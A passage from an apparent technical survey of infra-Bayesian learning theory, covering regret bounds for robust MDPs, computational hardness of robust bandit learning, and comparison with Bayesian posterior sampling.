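RUE and logical inductors use a similar method. Both set prices so that a family of bettors can't profit without limit, and the proofs show that any lasting error would give some bettor such a profit. The family for a logical inductor contains every efficiently computable trading strategy, so the inductor picks up any pattern that such a strategy could exploit. RUE has only one bettor for each hypothesis and two others, so it has no such guarantee for patterns outside its hypothesis class. But it has explicit bounds after any number of rounds, and it finds its prices by minimising a convex function, whereas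 Kosoy needed a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist.

RUE also doesn't address the problem that motivated logical induction. To settle the bets, it must calculate what each hypothesis allows, however long that takes, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is unsure what its own hypotheses imply. Appel and Kosoy think a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would require metacognition, the ability of an agent to reason about its own reasoning.

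## What bounds hold when actions change the state of the world?

In a bandit problem, the agent has the same actions with the same guarantees in every round. When actions change the state of the world, those guarantees can change too. For example, once a pump wears out, even the best action earns its owner less until someone repairs it. An agent can still achieve regret of order √T in such tasks if the world restarts after each episode.

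### Robust MDPs as games

An episode has H steps. At step h the agent sees the state s and takes an action a. A robust MDP $\mathbb{M}$ then gives a credal set $\mathbb{M}(h,s,a)$ of joint distributions over the reward and the next state. Nature may pick any distribution in the set. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every set contains a single distribution.

The earlier pump wears out with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 on each day it runs, and an overhaul repairs it with a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose its owner has three days. A day of running earns 1 if the pump is sound and 0.3 if it is worn, and a day of overhaul earns nothing.

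To find the maximin value, we start from the last day and work backwards. If $V_h(s)$ is the reward the agent can guarantee from step h onwards, then

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \min_{\mu\in\mathbb{M}(h,s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{(r,s')\sim\mu}\big[r + V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

| Days left | Guarantee if sound | Guarantee if worn | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Run |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.65 | Overhaul |
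| 3 | 2.62 | 1.26 | Overhaul |

A sound pump should always run. With two days left, it earns 1 today and in the worst case wears out with probability 0.2, which leaves an expected 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 for tomorrow. A worn pump would earn 0.6 if it ran on both days, but an overhaul guarantees an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

This is a two-player zero-sum game with states, also called a Markov or stochastic game. The agent picks an action, nature picks a distribution, and nature loses whatever the agent gains. If a credal set has finitely many corners, nature can limit the agent to its maximin value using only those corners. For a running pump, the corners are the probabilities 0.05 and 0.2. The agent sees whether the pump wore out but not which probability nature picked, so the relevant research is about games in which the agent can't see its opponent's moves.

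In the game studied by Tian and colleagues, both players move at the same time, whereas in a robust MDP nature moves second. A bound for simultaneous moves also covers robust MDPs with finitely many corners, because we can treat a complete list of nature's responses, one for each action the agent might take, as a single move. If the agent has four actions and nature has two possible responses to each, nature then has 16 moves. This larger number doesn't weaken the bound if the bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has.

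Appel and Kosoy call the setting of Tian and colleagues a special case of their own. That is right for games in which the opponent moves second, but Liu and colleagues pointed out in February 2026 that the resulting bound doesn't carry over to simultaneous moves. An opponent who moves second can usually hold the agent to a lower value than one who moves at the same time, as in the coin-matching game.

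### The first bound

The agent cannot learn the game's transition probabilities, even from unlimited data, because it does not see its opponent's moves. Tian and colleagues instead have it estimate the value of each state at each step, meaning the reward still to come, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited. In each state, the agent also runs a separate bandit algorithm related to Exp3, which learns from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

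With S states, A actions and T episodes, the agent's maximin regret is at most of order

$$H^2 (SA)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithms and a term H²S that doesn't grow with T. This holds once T reaches H³SA, and a larger bound applies before then. (Hindsight regret would be exponential in H, as the combination lock shows.) The number of moves available to the opponent doesn't appear. If the agent could see those moves, another algorithm in the same paper would have regret of order √(H⁵SABT), where B is the number of moves. That has a better exponent on T, but in a robust MDP the moves are hidden and B can be enormous.

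The exponent 2/3 comes from a tradeoff in how long the agent should remember. An example from Liu and colleagues (November 2026), which uses rewards instead of losses, shows the error from remembering too long. Suppose the first step of every episode leads to the same second state, which gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. A running average of that state's rewards is still 0.99 at the end. The bandit algorithm at the first step learns from this average, so the payoffs it receives over the last 10,000 episodes are too high by a total of about 9,950.

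A shorter memory makes the estimates noisier. If the agent effectively remembers W visits, a change can cause a loss of order W, and repeatedly relearning which actions are best adds a loss of about T/√W. The combined loss is smallest when W is about T^(2/3), which makes both losses of order T^(2/3). The simple bandit learner that played each arm in long blocks faced the same trade-off.

Liu and colleagues also proved that a closely related algorithm, which restarts the bandit algorithm in each state at intervals that grow by a fixed factor, has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3). A sharper analysis therefore can't improve the order of the worst-case bound for that variant.

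Such methods do better if nature seldom changes its behaviour. In February, Liu and colleagues added a test for changes and a restart whenever it detects one. If nature changes its policy L times, the regret is at most of order √(LT), ignoring the other quantities, and the agent doesn't need to know L in advance. For a million episodes and four changes, that is 2,000 instead of 10,000.

### A bound of order √T

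Appel and Kosoy's Corollary 3 gives an algorithm whose maximin regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

up to logarithms, however often nature changes its behaviour. It holds for every robust MDP that is *1-bounded*. This means that nature has some way of behaving, within its constraints, that keeps the agent's expected remaining reward at 1 or below. The limit has to hold at every step, in every state and after every action, whatever the agent's policy. The pump isn't 1-bounded, because its owner can guarantee 2.62, but dividing all the rewards by 3 makes it so. An episode can still bring in more than 1 when nature is generous. The condition only keeps the maximin value from exceeding 1, so the agent can't fall short by more than 1 per episode.

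The proof applies E2D to whole episodes, so the agent's "action" in each round is a complete policy, here a *Markov policy*, which gives the probability of each action in every state at every step. Even the pump has infinitely many such policies, so a bound that depended on their number would be useless.

Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from an estimate to a hypothesis step by step. At each step of an episode, they take the estimated distribution of the next reward and state and find its squared distance from the hypothesis's credal set. They add these distances up over the episode and average the total over the episodes that the estimate predicts. With this distance, their Theorem 4 limits the fuzzy coefficient to

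$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

The proof treats the choice of action in each state as a small bandit problem. It adds a bonus to the state's estimated value to cover what the agent might lose there through ignorance. If the agent reaches the state with probability q, the bonus is at most 2A/(γq), where γ is the weight on information in the 2021 version of the coefficient. A rarely reached state can have a large bonus, but the bonus counts only with probability q, so the factors of q cancel and each state contributes at most 2A/γ at each step.

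There are HS combinations of step and state, and the start of the episode adds another 2/γ. The total is 2(HSA+1)/γ, so the relation between the two coefficients gives

$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon \le \min_{\gamma>0}\left(\frac{2(HSA+1)}{\gamma} + \gamma\varepsilon^2\right) = 2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

The ε has to stand outside the square root. If it were inside, E2D's regret would grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T.

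The bonuses in this argument depend on how often the policy reaches each state, and the policy depends on the bonuses. Appel and Kosoy resolve this circularity with a fixed-point theorem, which shows that some policy is consistent with its own bonuses. A single Markov policy is therefore enough, although it may still randomise its actions in each state. In the comparable proof by Foster and colleagues for ordinary MDPs, the agent draws one of several policies at random.

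### Simpler hypotheses

E2D also needs an estimator, and the full class of robust MDPs is too large to estimate. A credal set can have any convex shape, and no finite list of numbers describes all of them. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by replacing each hypothesis with a simpler one that makes a prediction about only one action in each state.

For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis has a recommended action, a number f(s′) between 0 and 1 for each possible next state s′, and a constant c. If the agent takes the recommended action, the distribution of the reward r and the next state must satisfy

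$$\mathbb{E}[r + f(s')] \ge c.$$

If the agent takes any other action, anything can happen.

A suitable choice is to recommend the action with the best worst case and set f and c to the original hypothesis's maximin values. On the pump's first day, with all rewards divided by 3, the recommended action for a sound pump is to run it, f is 0.62 for "sound" and 0.22 for "worn", and c is 0.87. The resulting hypothesis allows everything the original allows, and more. For example, nature could now cut the day's reward from 0.33 to 0.25, as long as it kept the pump sound.

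An environment that obeys the original hypothesis also obeys the simpler one, because the maximin value is by definition a lower limit on the reward plus the value of the next state. Adding up the inequalities over the steps of an episode shows that an agent that always follows the recommendations is guaranteed the same total as before. The two hypotheses therefore have the same maximin value, and any regret bound for the simpler one holds for the original.

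A simpler hypothesis has about S numbers for each of the HS combinations of step and state, or HS² in all. Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator for this class whose inaccuracy bound β is of order HS², up to logarithms. The main term of the regret bound for E2D is then of order

$$T \cdot \sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}} = H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

Overestimation adds only a term of order H√T.

The estimator is again a market, but most of its bettors each bet on only one combination of step, state and action, and only in episodes that reach it. The estimate might therefore predict frequent visits to a state that nature never lets the agent reach. Errors about that state would count towards the inaccuracy, because the distance is measured along the predicted episodes, but the bettors there would never bet. Appel and Kosoy add bettors who profit when the agent reaches a state less often than the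 estimate predicts. These bettors stake more when a hypothesis disagrees more with the estimate about that state.

### How many episodes it takes

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound for a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps is about 632√T after T episodes. Since regret can't exceed 1 per episode, the bound is informative only after 400,000 episodes. The bound is about 0.63 per episode after a million episodes and 0.06 after a hundred million.

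The earlier bound is about 342 × T^(2/3). Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, or 10 per episode, while Appel and Kosoy's condition keeps the benchmark for a whole episode to at most 1. To compare the bounds fairly, we should divide the earlier one by H, which is 10 here. The new bound then falls below it only after 40 million episodes, compared with 40 episodes without the adjustment.

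| Episodes | Tian and colleagues, rescaled (regret per episode) | Appel and Kosoy (regret per episode) |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 40 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| 10 billion | 0.016 | 0.0063 |

On the common scale, the two bounds cross after about S⁷A episodes. With 20 states instead of 10, that is about 5 billion episodes. The older algorithm therefore has the better guarantee for most feasible tasks, and it also needs far less computation.

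The √T bound that Liu and colleagues proved in November 2026 is the first for simultaneous moves. They count the states at different steps separately. Converted to the scale of the table, with S states at each step, their bound is of order

$$H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AT}.$$

This bound is also 632√T in the example, because S and H are both 10. It is the smaller of the two √T bounds when there are more states than steps.

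Their algorithm keeps a long list of candidate tables, each with a predicted future reward for every state. A table loses weight if its prediction for a state exceeds the reward received there plus its prediction for the next state. This is much the same inequality as in Appel and Kosoy's simpler hypotheses, so both proofs replace a model of the world with a table of values. However, the opponent must choose a Markov policy before each episode, whereas in Appel and Kosoy's setting nature can respond to earlier steps of the same episode.

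It isn't clear how much further these bounds can fall. Lower bounds for ordinary MDPs also apply here, and Liu and colleagues cite one of order √(HSAT) on this scale, or 20√T in the example. The best possible regret is therefore between 20√T and 632√T, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### Must the agent know the credal sets?

Most other research on reinforcement learning in robust MDPs assumes much more about the credal sets. According to Appel and Kosoy, each set is usually a ball, containing every distribution within some distance of a central one, and the agent trains in the ordinary MDP formed by the centres. This suits an engineer who has a good simulator and wants a policy that still works where reality differs from it, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn from reality.

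Appel and Kosoy cite one exception, a 2013 paper by Lim, Xu and Mannor, in which the agent learns directly from the robust MDP. But in that paper, each credal set is either a single distribution or a set the agent already knows.

The bound in Corollary 3 doesn't require such knowledge, because it holds for every 1-bounded robust MDP with the given states, actions and episode length. In the two 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues, the agent also starts without knowing how the opponent can affect it. However, none of these agents learns the credal sets, because nature could keep the pump's probability of wear at 0.05 forever, and the agent could then never tell from the data that 0.2 had been possible.

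### Unbroken runs, hidden states and large worlds

All of these bounds hold only if the world restarts. For a single run without restarts, Kosoy's theorem shows that classes of communicating hypotheses are learnable, but it gives no rate. Wei, Hong and Lu proved finite-time bounds for games without restarts in 2017, but their agent sees the opponent's moves. No comparable bound is known for an agent that can't see them.

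The theorem of Tian and colleagues allows each episode to start in an arbitrary state, so one could apply it to a long run by treating blocks of the run as episodes. But an agent could then fall into a trap and still have low regret.

The bounds also assume that the agent sees the state. If it doesn't, it can treat its whole record of actions and observations as the state, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 4 actions and 2 possible observations per step, there are 8⁹ (about 134 million) possible records by the tenth step, which makes any bound that grows with the number of states useless.

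Large state spaces cause the same problem even when the agent observes the full state. With 1,000 states instead of 10, Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes informative only after 400 billion episodes. Merging similar states would reduce their number, but it would also widen the credal sets and could lower the maximin value. Kosoy's linear constraints removed the number of arms from the regret bound for bandits, but none of the bounds for robust MDPs removes the number of states.

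## Can a low-regret learner run in polynomial time?

The regret bounds for IUCB and E2D limit how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. Kosoy asked when IUCB or some other low-regret algorithm could run efficiently. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak answered this for one class of linear constraints and showed that several slightly larger classes are intractable. The question is still open for the √T robust-MDP algorithms.

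### What counts as efficient

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n = 50, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in 125,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^15.

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it chooses each arm in time polynomial in T and in |φ|, the length of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most

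$$\mathrm{poly}(|\phi|)\cdot T^{1-\alpha}$$

for some fixed α > 0. The same standard appears in work on ordinary learning. Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016), in *Online Sparse Linear Regression*, studied a learner that makes predictions from a few features of each example. They found an algorithm with regret of order √T that keeps records for every possible subset of features, and proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve T^(1−α) under a standard assumption about computation.

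It might seem enough to ask for any regret that grows more slowly than T, but a learner could meet that requirement by stalling. Suppose a learner has regret √T but needs 2^d steps for each decision, where d is the number of parameters. A lazy version plays an arbitrary arm for the first 2^d rounds and only then starts to learn. By that time 2^d is no more than T, so the running time is polynomial in T. With 40 parameters, the lazy learner wastes about a trillion rounds. Yet its regret is always at most about

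$$2d\cdot\frac{T}{\log_2 T},$$

which is a polynomial in d times a function that grows more slowly than T. (During the wasted rounds, log₂ T is at most d, so the bound is at least T and permits anything.) This is known as Pitt's delaying trick. The stricter definition excludes it. After 2^d rounds the lazy learner may have lost 2^d, whereas the definition allows only a polynomial in d times 2^((1−α)d), which is smaller once d is large.

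### Arms and outcomes in balls

In the tractable case, the arms x and the outcomes y are vectors, and each kind fills a Euclidean ball, such as a line segment, a disc or a solid ball. The reward is a·x + b·y, with known a and b. A hypothesis says that the mean outcome satisfies

$$Cy + Bx + e = 0,$$

where the agent doesn't know the matrices C and B or the vector e. This is narrower than IUCB's setting because C doesn't depend on the arm. The arm can shift the plane of possible means but can't tilt it.

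For example, let the arm be a number x from −1 to 1 and the outcome a point (u, s) in a disc of radius 1, with reward s. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the mean of u is 0.6x. Nature can then make the mean of s as low as −√(1 − 0.36x²), which is −1 for x = 0 and −0.8 for x = 1 or x = −1. The agent should play x = 1 or x = −1, but it has to learn how u depends on x.

The planes must also stay away from tangency, so their sine must be at least some S > 0. In the example, the sine is 0.8 at x = 1. As with IUCB, a tiny sine would let small errors in the equations cause large errors in the guaranteed reward. The description length |φ| includes the value of 1/S itself, so an efficient learner's regret may grow polynomially with 1/S.

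### A learner with fixed blocks

Kosoy and Pathak combine each arm and outcome into one vector w = (1, x, y) with q coordinates. Under the true equations, every possible mean gives a vector in a linear subspace L. In the example, q is 4 and L contains the vectors whose third coordinate is 0.6 times the second.

IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards the ones that fail. This learner instead starts with almost no outcomes that it considers possible, and adds more as it sees them. It keeps an ellipsoid, the set of all w with

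$$w^{\top} V^{-1} w \le 1,$$

where V is a matrix that begins as the identity divided by n. The ellipsoid is therefore a small ball at first, of radius 1/√n. The learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, choose that arm. Otherwise, find each arm's lowest reward among the outcomes inside, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
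3. If the average gives a vector w outside the ellipsoid, add ww^⊤ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include it.

Suppose the average outcome was (0.6, 0.2) in a block at x = 1 and (0, 0.1) in a block at x = 0. The ellipsoid then also contains the vector halfway between the two, so the learner expects roughly (0.3, 0.15) from the arm x = 0.5, which it has never played. Nature may be able to produce much lower values of s, in which case the learner's estimate of the worst case is too high. This does no harm until nature produces such values, and when it does, the learner stretches the ellipsoid.

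Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of V, which is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume. The vectors w have limited length, which limits how much the volume can grow, so there are at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) stretches. The learner may do badly throughout a block that ends in a stretch, which adds regret of order n. Together, these blocks add regret of about n log n.

In every other block, the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid. The average reward is therefore at least the worst case that the learner calculated for its chosen arm, which is at least the one it calculated for the truly best arm. That calculation can be too low only because of noise. An average over n rounds has an error of about 1/√n, so everything in the ellipsoid lies within roughly that distance of L. The learner thus loses about 1/√n per round, or T/√n in all. Its total regret is of order

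$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

As mentioned earlier, blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds balance the two terms and give regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm.

### Ending bad blocks early

The fixed-block learner finishes a block even if the arm's outcomes are clearly surprising after ten rounds. To improve on this, the learner needs a measure of surprise that it can check after every round and that also bounds its regret.

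Let p(x, y) = w^⊤V^(−1)w, which is above 1 for outcomes outside the ellipsoid and small for familiar ones. Instead of ignoring the outcomes outside, the improved learner considers every outcome in the ball D but adds a penalty for unfamiliar ones. It picks the arm with the highest score

$$U(x) = \min_{y\in D}\big[r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y)\big].$$

The matrix V now starts as the identity. With high probability, the reward for any arm and outcome falls short of that arm's true guarantee by at most c√p, where c depends on the dimensions and S but only logarithmically on T. Also,

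$$c\sqrt p \le \lambda p + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda},$$

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. An arm's score is therefore at most c²/(4λ) below its true guarantee. Since the learner picks the highest score, that score is at least the maximin value f* minus c²/(4λ). For the chosen arm x and every outcome y, this gives

$$f^* - r(x,y) \le \lambda\, p(x,y) + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

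The reward is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages. If the learner has played the arm n times with average outcome ȳ, its regret in the block so far is at most

$$\lambda\, n\, p(x,\bar y) + \frac{n c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The learner can calculate n·p(x, ȳ) after each round, and it ends the block when the product reaches 1. The block lasts about 4 rounds if p stays near 0.25 and about 10,000 if p stays near 0.0001. The last round can push the product above 1, but never above 4.

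At the end of a block, the learner adds n·ww^⊤ to V, where w comes from the average outcome. The squared noise in an average of n outcomes is about 1/n, so the factor n gives every block's noise the same total weight, however short the block was. The determinant at least doubles each time, which limits the number of blocks to order log T. Each block costs at most 4λ, and each round costs a further c²/(4λ), so the total is of order

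$$\lambda\log T + \frac{T}{\lambda}.$$

Choosing λ = √T balances the terms and gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, given their accumulated notes, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.

The constants are again large. Suppose the arms and outcomes have five dimensions each, the reward is one coordinate of the outcome, and S = 1, the best possible value. The full bound falls below the trivial limit of 2 per round only after about 11 trillion rounds. The computing demands are milder, since this learner would have to choose a new arm at most about 200 times in a million rounds.

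### How the learner finds its arm

Each of those 200 choices is a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Finding the minimum is a standard convex problem, but finding the maximum isn't. In the disc example, an arm's guarantee is lowest in the middle and highest at both ends. Scores have this bowl shape in general, so a method that climbs uphill from one arm can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the best score.

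Kosoy and Pathak use *duality* to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The penalty is a square, and one can write any square as a maximum:

$$w^2 = \max_z\left(zw - \frac{z^2}{4}\right).$$

For w = 3, the best z is 6, which gives 18 − 9 = 9. The same identity for vectors replaces the penalty with a maximum over a vector z. A minimax theorem then allows the minimum over outcomes and the maximum over z to trade places, because the expression is linear in y and concave in z. Once z is fixed, finding the worst outcome in a ball is easy, since it lies directly opposite the direction of increasing reward. After rescaling both balls to radius 1, the learner's problem is

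$$\max_{x,\,z}\left[a\cdot x + z_0 + z_X\cdot x - \lVert b+z_D\rVert - \frac{z^{\top}Vz}{4\lambda}\right],$$

where z₀, z_X and z_D are the parts of z that correspond to 1, x and y. The arm x ranges over the unit ball and z over a ball of radius 4λ.

The problem is now only a maximisation. A new variable t ≥ 0 with ‖b + z_D‖² ≤ t² can replace the length ‖b + z_D‖, since maximising −t makes t equal to it. The resulting problem has a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have.

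The problem is still non-concave because of the product z_X · x, and non-concave problems are often intractable. However, *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of quadratic constraints, if at least one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. The algorithm's answer is approximate, but its running time grows polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. The learner can therefore set the accuracy so that its score is within 1/T of the best, which adds at most 1 to its total regret. The fixed-block learner can use the same method, with nine constraints and an additional problem to check whether any arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid.

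### Why no learner can beat √T

The ordinary linear bandit is a special case of this setting, as it was for IUCB. The outcome is the reward, and each hypothesis fixes its mean at θ·x for some vector θ of length at most 1. The maximin value is then the highest θ·x, which is also the benchmark in the ordinary problem. Nature may choose the reward distributions of any ordinary linear bandit with that θ, and the learner then has the same experience and regret as in that bandit.

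Every lower bound for such bandits therefore also applies here. Kosoy and Pathak use the order-√T lower bound that Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) proved in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*. No algorithm can improve the exponent, even with unlimited computation.

Regret also depends on the dimension. For ordinary bandits whose arms form the unit sphere in d dimensions, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008) proved in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* that the best possible regret is of order d√T. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, matched this rate with a very fast algorithm for solid balls and ellipsoids. In the special case above, the robust learner's bound is also of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so allowing for much more adversarial environments causes little loss in the rate.

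### Learning is at least as hard as planning

To show that other classes are intractable, Kosoy and Pathak first consider *planning*, the problem of finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. Any efficient learner can be used as a planner. One runs it against a simulated nature that answers each arm with the worst outcome the hypothesis allows, or nearly the worst. The learner's regret is then the total amount by which its arms fall short of the best guarantee. If the regret is low, most of these arms are good, so the planner can return the arm from a random round.

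Suppose a learner has regret √T and the planner must find an arm within 0.01 of the best. A simulation of 360,000 rounds finds one with probability at least two thirds. If the regret were of order T/log T, the same argument would require more than 10^260 rounds. The reduction therefore relies on the stricter definition of efficiency.

It follows that if planning is *NP-hard*, so is learning. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

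### Corners and products

The next table shows how little needs to change. A *polytope* is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube, and a *simplex* is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions.

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | No, if NP-hard problems are intractable |
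| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No, on the same condition |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | No, on the same condition |

Because scores are convex, the best arm in a polytope is always at a corner. A simplex has few corners, so the agent can run Exp3 on them. A cube in 100 dimensions has 200 facets but 2^100 corners, which is too many to run Exp3 on directly.

The proof for polytopes uses the *maximum cut* problem, which is to split the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An arm gives each point i a number x_i from −1 to 1. For each link between points i and j, one coordinate of the mean outcome must equal a small constant times x_i − x_j. The reward is another coordinate, which nature makes as low as the ball allows. As in the disc example, nature has less room to lower it when the other coordinates are large. The best arm therefore maximises the sum of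 (x_i − x_j)² over all links, which it does by giving one group 1 and the other −1. Finding that arm solves the maximum cut problem. If the arms formed a ball, the maximum would be an eigenvalue of a matrix, which is easy to compute.

Ordinary linear bandits don't have this difficulty, because maximising a linear function over a polytope is easy. Dani and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm for that case. Its regret bound is worse than that of their slower algorithm by only a factor of the square root of the dimension. In the robust problem, taking the worst case over nature's choices turns the linear reward into a convex function, which is hard to maximise over a polytope.

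When the outcomes form a simplex, the proof again uses maximum cuts. The agent now sends limited flows along the links, and its guaranteed reward is proportional to the sum of the sizes of the net flows at all the points. The best plan divides the points into senders and receivers. With k links between the two groups, the highest total is 2√k, so the agent must find the largest cut. This case matters in practice because the probabilities of finitely many outcomes form a simplex. The result concerns how the difficulty grows with the number of outcomes, so it doesn't show that a problem with eight outcomes is hard.

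*Trilinear* equations allow the arm to multiply the outcome, so it can tilt the plane as well as shift it. A chain of such equations can force one outcome coordinate to be proportional to a product of two arm coordinates, and another to a product of three. If the reward adds up chosen triple products, the agent has to maximise a cubic function over a ball. For a suitable function built from a graph, the square of the maximum over the unit ball is

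$$\frac{2}{27}\left(1-\frac{1}{\omega}\right),$$

where ω is the size of the graph's largest clique. Finding ω is NP-hard. In this construction every hypothesis fixes the same mean outcome for each arm, so the agent has nothing to learn, yet it still can't find the best arm efficiently. The equations also fit IUCB's general setting, so no efficient algorithm can cover all of that setting unless NP-hard problems are tractable.

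### When planning is easy but learning is hard

A fast planning algorithm doesn't guarantee a fast learning algorithm. One of Kosoy and Pathak's examples amounts to choosing a team of k people from a group of n. After each round, the agent sees which pairs in the whole group get along, and its reward is the fraction of pairs in its team that do. Each possible team has one hypothesis, under which all pairs in that team get along, with no constraint on the other pairs. Planning is trivial because the best choice under a hypothesis is the corresponding team, which guarantees a reward of 1.

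Suppose nature shows the same pattern of pairs in every round, and some team of 10 has no bad pairs. The hypothesis for that team is true, so the maximin value is 1. A team of 10 has 45 pairs, so any team with a bad pair loses at least 1/45 per round. A learner with low regret must therefore find a team without bad pairs, which is the same as finding a clique of size 10 in a graph. This problem is NP-hard when the team size is part of the input. The agent sees the whole pattern after one round, so the only obstacle is computing time.

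This can also happen when hypotheses fix every reward. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of ordinary bandits in which two pulls are enough to identify the best arm, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms.

Kosoy and Pathak ask which subroutines, besides a planner, would be enough to make learning efficient. In the team example, a subroutine that finds a hypothesis consistent with the observations would help, since the agent could then play the team that the hypothesis specifies. But Brukhim and colleagues showed that their class already has an efficient algorithm for finding a reward function that fits the data, so this kind of subroutine isn't enough by itself in general.

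## How do the bounds compare with classical Bayesian reinforcement learning?

A classical Bayesian agent has a prior over complete environments, and the standard theorems bound its average regret over that prior. Infra-Bayesian bounds hold for each hypothesis in a class, whatever nature does within that hypothesis's constraints. The proofs have much in common, and the best rate is often √T in both theories.

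### Regret averaged over a prior

Let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment θ. If ζ is a prior over environments, the *Bayesian regret* of π is

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\zeta}\left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)\right].$$

In the heaven and hell example, every policy has a normalised Bayesian regret of 0.5 if the two environments have equal weights. No prior is harder than this, because an agent that tosses a fair coin has a regret of 0.5 in both environments. The lowest possible worst-case regret therefore equals the Bayesian regret under the hardest prior.

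*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves this equality for MDPs of fixed length, assuming that regret is bounded, that the environments form a compact set, and that each policy's regret changes continuously with the environment. Under these assumptions, a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior also bounds the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The policy that achieves this worst-case regret may differ from the one a Bayesian would choose, and the theorem doesn't identify it.

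### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling* is another name for Thompson sampling. In an episodic MDP, the agent draws a complete MDP from its current beliefs at the start of each episode, follows the optimal policy for that MDP until the episode ends, and then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

A bandit with n arms shows why this works. Let p(a) be the probability, given the history, that arm a is the best. Posterior sampling pulls each arm with exactly this probability. Let m(a) be the reward the agent expects from arm a, and m*(a) the reward it would expect if it learned that a was the best arm. The expected regret in the round is then

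$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big[m^*(a) - m(a)\big].$$

If m*(a) is far above m(a), the reward from arm a is good evidence about whether a is the best arm. The agent therefore expects to learn a lot in a round with high expected regret. More precisely, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the square of the expected regret is at most n/2 times the information the agent expects to gain about which arm is best.

The *entropy* of the agent's beliefs, the sum of p(a) ln(1/p(a)) over all arms, measures how much it has left to learn. Each gain in information lowers the expected entropy, which can't fall below zero, so the total gain is at most the entropy at the start. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Together, these facts give

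$$\mathrm{BR} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \mathrm{Ent}\; T},$$

where Ent is the starting entropy. With 10 arms that are equally likely to be the best, Ent is 2.30 and the bound is about 339 after 10,000 rounds. If the agent is 90 percent sure which arm is best and divides the rest of its belief equally, Ent is 0.54 and the bound is about 165. The lower figure is an average over the prior, so it gives little assurance in the cases where the agent's favourite arm turns out not to be the best.

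### Bounds for episodic tasks

The same argument works for MDPs, but most classical papers allow a reward of up to 1 at each of the H steps in an episode. Dividing their bounds by H makes them comparable to the robust bounds, which assume a total reward of at most 1 per episode. After this division, an early (2013) bound for posterior sampling is of order S√(HAT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T episodes. It assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

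Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, let the probabilities differ between steps and allow almost any prior that treats the steps independently. Since an agent doesn't need to identify its environment exactly, they group environments so that the best policy for one earns nearly the same reward in every other member of its group. The agent then has to learn only which group it is in. On the common scale, their bound is of order

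$$\lambda\sqrt{SAT},$$

where λ measures how much the best achievable future reward differs between states. It is at most H + 1, and at most D + 1 if the agent can get from any state to any other in D steps. The bound holds in the limit of many episodes.

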